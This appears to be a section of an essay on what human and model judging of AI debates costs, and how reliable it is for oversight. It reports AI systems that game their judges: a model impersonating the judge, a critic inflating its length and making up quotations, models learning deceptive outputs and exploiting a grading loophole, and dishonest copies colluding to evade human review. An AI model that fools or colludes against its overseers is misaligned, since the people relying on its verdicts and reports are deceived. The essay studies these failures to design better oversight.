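A review takes much longer when each check is unlikely to find an error. In the paper's example, an AI writes a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, and the organizer checks them at random. If one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. An organizer who does 90% of checks properly needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, so going through the whole list twice would be quicker. The protocol also rejects the schedule at the first failed check, even if the organizer simply misread a time. To accept a correct schedule at least 90% of the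 time, the organizer could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks.

Looking again at each failed check would prevent most of these wrongful rejections but would take more time. Nobody has yet measured *c* for people reviewing real arguments by AI systems. The disagreements over Ought's film reviews suggest that 99% would be too high an estimate for anything that takes judgment.

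## What would human judging of AI debates cost at scale?

As with the councillor's bridge disputes, a judge who studies a field for *F* hours and hears *n* debates in it, at *c* hours each, spends *F*/*n* + *c* hours per debate. For *N* debates with *J* judges each, this gives:

total hours = *N* × *J* × (*F*/*n* + *c*)

The COVID-19 origins debate had two judges, who spent about 100 hours each. A thousand debates like it would take 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work for one person. At the $50 an hour those judges earned, this would cost $10 million. If one person judged each debate in 11 minutes, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a thousand debates would take about 183 hours and cost about $9,000 at the same rate.

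A large AI company could afford $10 million. Finding enough judges would be harder, because if each judged only one debate, the company would need 2,000 people as well prepared as van Treuren and Stansifer. Having each judge do several debates in the same field would reduce both the cost and the number of judges needed. The table's totals are for 1,000 debates with two judges each. Its splits between learning and judging time are assumptions, because nobody recorded how the COVID-19 judges divided their hours.

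| Assumed hours of study | Assumed hours per debate | Total if each judge hears one debate | Total if each judge hears 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 200,000 | 181,000 |
| 40 | 60 | 200,000 | 124,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 200,000 | 48,000 |

The last row is barely possible, because listening alone took the COVID-19 judges about 15 hours. In the middle row, staying in one field saves $3.8 million, and 100 judges can do the work of 2,000, but each would be busy for more than seven months.

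### How many verdicts does training need?

Training an AI system can take many more than a thousand verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics, using another model's verdicts as the reward. Each training step used 64 answers and each run lasted at least 150 steps, so the judge gave at least 9,600 verdicts per run. These runs involved no debate, but a system trained by debate also needs a verdict for every answer it learns from. People would need 1,760 hours to give 9,600 verdicts at 11 minutes each, and 960,000 hours at 100 hours each.

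Hiring more judges shortens training only up to a point, because the model has to learn from one batch of verdicts before it produces the next batch of answers. Even with a separate judge for each of the 64 answers in a batch, 150 training steps of 100 hours each would take 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years. With 11-minute steps, training would take about 28 hours. Developers can collect human verdicts in advance, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that these become less suited to the model as training changes it.

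The formal theory requires only a couple of dozen queries per debate, but it doesn't establish how many debates a model needs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes research on scalable oversight for ignoring how a model learns the right answers.

The most direct evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used no human verdicts in training. One copy of a Gemini model, "Alice", solved a competition mathematics problem, and another copy, "Bob", criticized the solution. A weaker Gemini model then judged eight times whether Alice's answer was right, and the average of its votes set the reward. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure how well the training worked.

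When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the correct answers set the reward. The two-point gain is modest, but her accuracy with Bob also held steady after the peak, which matters more because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

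In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fast human verdicts "hopelessly impractical" for tasks where one attempt runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which takes 50 hours to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to act as judges when future models are trained, while people write the debate rules, audit the results and improve the rules.

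So debate training may need no human verdicts on problems with an answer key, but on other problems someone still has to check whether the model judge is being fooled.

### Errors that training can exploit

A judge who is right 70% of the time can be a good or bad source of reward, depending on the pattern of the mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the correct answer to every question wins about 70% of its debates, and training favors it. If the judge is always wrong about the same 30% of questions, training teaches false answers to those questions. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system learns to exploit errors that its judge repeats.

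The critic can do this too. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less prevented this, but leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. Bob still put claims in bold and capital letters under the limit. He made up quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge.

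Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers had rewritten one side of most debates to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim that might anchor the judge's view. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary change of style would probably matter less, although training debaters also keeps whatever sways the judge.

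This kind of test is cheap. The participants' base pay was $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so 400 of them cost about $1,800 before bonuses. A developer could run one on its own judges before training begins, although it would reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for.

A system can learn to exploit a flaw in its judge from few examples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a model judge built to accept any answer that left out the usual box around the final result. The system in training was exploiting this flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. At 11 minutes per verdict, human judges would accept that many in 55 hours of work. In another run, only five of 76,800 answers left out the box, and the system never learned the exploit. A flaw may therefore do no harm for a long time because the system hasn't come across it.

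Models seem to lose less accuracy in training when the judge is stronger. Wang compared 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. With one small judge, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept essentially every answer. With the strongest judge, the same model's accuracy stayed at 33%, and the share of answers accepted rose from 47% to 58%. Even the strongest judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

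The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly the model in training would fool it. The gap in ability between the two predicted this less well, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. All of the models were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters in the judges, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models or people. Judges of the same size from different developers also differed widely, so a developer would have to test the judge it planned to use.

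### Having people judge only some of the debates

The simplest way to cut the cost is to have people judge only a random sample of the debates. If two people judge each of 100 debates out of the 1,000, and each person spends 100 hours per debate, the total falls to 20,000 hours, or $1 million. The sample gives a fair estimate of how often the other verdicts are wrong, as long as the human verdicts are reliable and the debaters can't tell which debates people will see.

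A random sample of debates can easily miss rare errors. If ten of the 1,000 debates contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 35% of the time. If the system is still in training, the 900 debates outside the sample also need verdicts, which have to come from another source.

A developer can instead send people the debates that a model has trouble judging. The saving depends on how well the model detects its own mistakes, so two model judges with nearly identical accuracy could have very different costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. These systems weren't debating, but if the same shares applied to 1,000 debates at 200 hours each, the difference would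 be 19,200 hours, or almost $1 million.

A model judge that has been fooled is often confident, so people who see only the cases it finds difficult will miss those errors. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested a judge that had to solve each problem before it read the answer it was grading. On a task the judge couldn't solve, the system it was grading learned to reproduce the judge's mistakes, and the scores looked excellent throughout.

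Judging a random sample of the easy-looking debates gives some protection against missed errors. Suppose a developer can pay for 100 human verdicts and uses 70 on difficult debates and 30 on a random sample of the rest. The sample has a 96% chance of including at least one error if 10% of the verdicts on easy-looking debates are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 1% are.

The debaters could also do some of the sorting. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers change their minds as they look for the point on which their disagreement depends. The judge then sees either an agreed answer or a narrower dispute. AI judges were right on 62.1% of difficult test questions with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. If people judged only the remaining disputes, they would hear fewer and shorter debates.

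But two advisers can agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The judge will then almost certainly accept the wrong answer. Their method also assumes the advisers are trying to find the truth. Two copies of a dishonest system could agree on a falsehood to avoid a human judge, so the agreed answers would need random checks too.

### Specialists and panels

Specialists need less study time, but debaters can more easily tailor their arguments to a small group of them. If 100 people judge all the debates in a field, and most of them trained in the same few departments, they will probably share some assumptions. An AI debater trained on thousands of their verdicts may learn what those assumptions are. Bringing in new judges from time to time would help, but it would add study hours.

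Adding judges to each debate multiplies the whole cost and doesn't correct mistakes they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors overlapped substantially, even between models from different companies.

A panel therefore needs a diverse set of judges. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2026 in which Voudouris and colleagues found that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The human panels that Carro and colleagues tested were only slightly more accurate than single judges, but the debaters had not been trained to exploit those judges. Diversity should matter most when they have been.

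A developer could have one person judge each debate and add a second judge from a different field for one debate in ten. This would raise the cost by about 10%, whereas adding a second judge to every debate would double it. The developer could learn from the judges' disagreements which kinds of argument divide people with different training, but this wouldn't reveal arguments that fool both judges.

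### Replacing the human judge with a model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how well models judged answers from stronger models. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. A "proposer" solved each problem, a "critic" agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

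Judges were scored on how well they recognized right and wrong answers, with equal weight on each. Adding the critic raised their scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. This is more useful for training than recognizing more right answers, because a system rewarded for a wrong answer will produce more like it.

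Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had started summarizing the disagreement instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends auditing both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before using debate on a new kind of task.

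Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If the same were true of human judges, they could read one answer and one objection and skip the rest. This would save little work in a case like the COVID-19 debate, where most of the work was checking and writing. Skipping the later rounds might also remove the exchanges that narrow a dispute to something a layperson can check. Those exchanges matter less when the judge is a model that can run through a program by itself.

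The critic also made up for a weaker judge. On the programming problems, the smaller and larger judges both scored 85 with a single critique, while the larger judge scored 80 when given only the solution. If the same holds for people, paying for an expert judge would add little once there was a good critic, but nobody has tested this with human judges.

A developer who relies on a model judge can use a few careful human verdicts to correct the bias in a large number of model verdicts. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* concludes that, for evaluating frontier models, methods of this kind can't beat having twice as many high-quality labels. Adding any number of model verdicts to 100 careful human ones would then help no more than adding another 100 human ones.

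Using a stronger model instead of people to check the judge is cheaper but less safe. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that systems trained on the verdicts of reasoning models learned to write deceptive outputs. These outputs scored well both with the stronger model used as the standard of quality and on a widely used benchmark, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

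### What the debate safety case asks of people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI company that uses a debate-trained system for its own AI research. UK AISI describes research tasks that would take people five to 15 days, or 40 to 120 hours of work, not counting the computing time for experiments. If a judge spent 100 hours on each result, the company would save little or no time by using the system, though the judge might not have been able to do the research.

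The sketch therefore uses a simulated human judge, a model that predicts what people would decide. This model judges debates both during training and while the system is in use, because every answer or action is debated. The company has to show that people's verdicts don't contain too much systematic error, and that the simulation doesn't add too much of its own. Random errors matter less, since they should cancel out over many debates.

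UK AISI suggests gathering evidence about people through trial debates on questions from fields like mathematics, where the verdicts can be compared with known answers. Good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. The sketch also leaves open how much systematic error would be acceptable, and it lists good human input among the parts of the case that will probably be hardest to get right.

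To be 95% confident that judges are wrong less than 5% of the time about one kind of claim, a company would need them to judge 59 trial debates without a mistake. For 20 kinds of claim, it would need 1,180 debates. These would take 216 hours at 11 minutes each, but judges who are wrong 30% of the time, as they were in the 11-minute experiment, would have almost no chance of judging 59 debates without a mistake. At 100 hours each, the trials would take 118,000 hours.

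Finished research papers would get a stricter check. Each paper would go through several debates, and the company would use it only if the judge found it sound in every one. If each debate were right 70% of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, three debates would stop 97% of false papers but also reject about two-thirds of the sound ones. More accurate judges would reject fewer sound papers. Repeating the debate gives little protection against an error that the judge makes every time.

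The sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm. The system works in an offline data center that the company regularly resets. Limiting the sketch to low-stakes uses is partly a way to save human effort, since a company that can tolerate a few wrong verdicts doesn't need people to examine every one.

### Many quick verdicts or fewer careful ones?

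A developer that uses people mainly to audit a model judge can work out what a more accurate human verdict is worth. Suppose the model judge is right in 90% of debates early in training and 80% later, because the debaters have learned to exploit it. If the human verdicts are always right, the developer needs about 200 debates from each stage for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

If the human judges are right only 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will agree with the model in 66% of the early debates and 62% of the later ones. This difference is much smaller than with error-free judges, so the developer needs about 2,250 debates from each stage, or about 825 hours of judging at 11 minutes per verdict. Error-free verdicts would take slightly less time in total even if each took two hours.

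Nobody knows whether two hours would be enough to produce such verdicts on a difficult technical question. The calculation also assumes that people and the model make different mistakes. If the same arguments fool both, their verdicts will still agree, and the developer will need debates with known answers to discover the shared mistakes.
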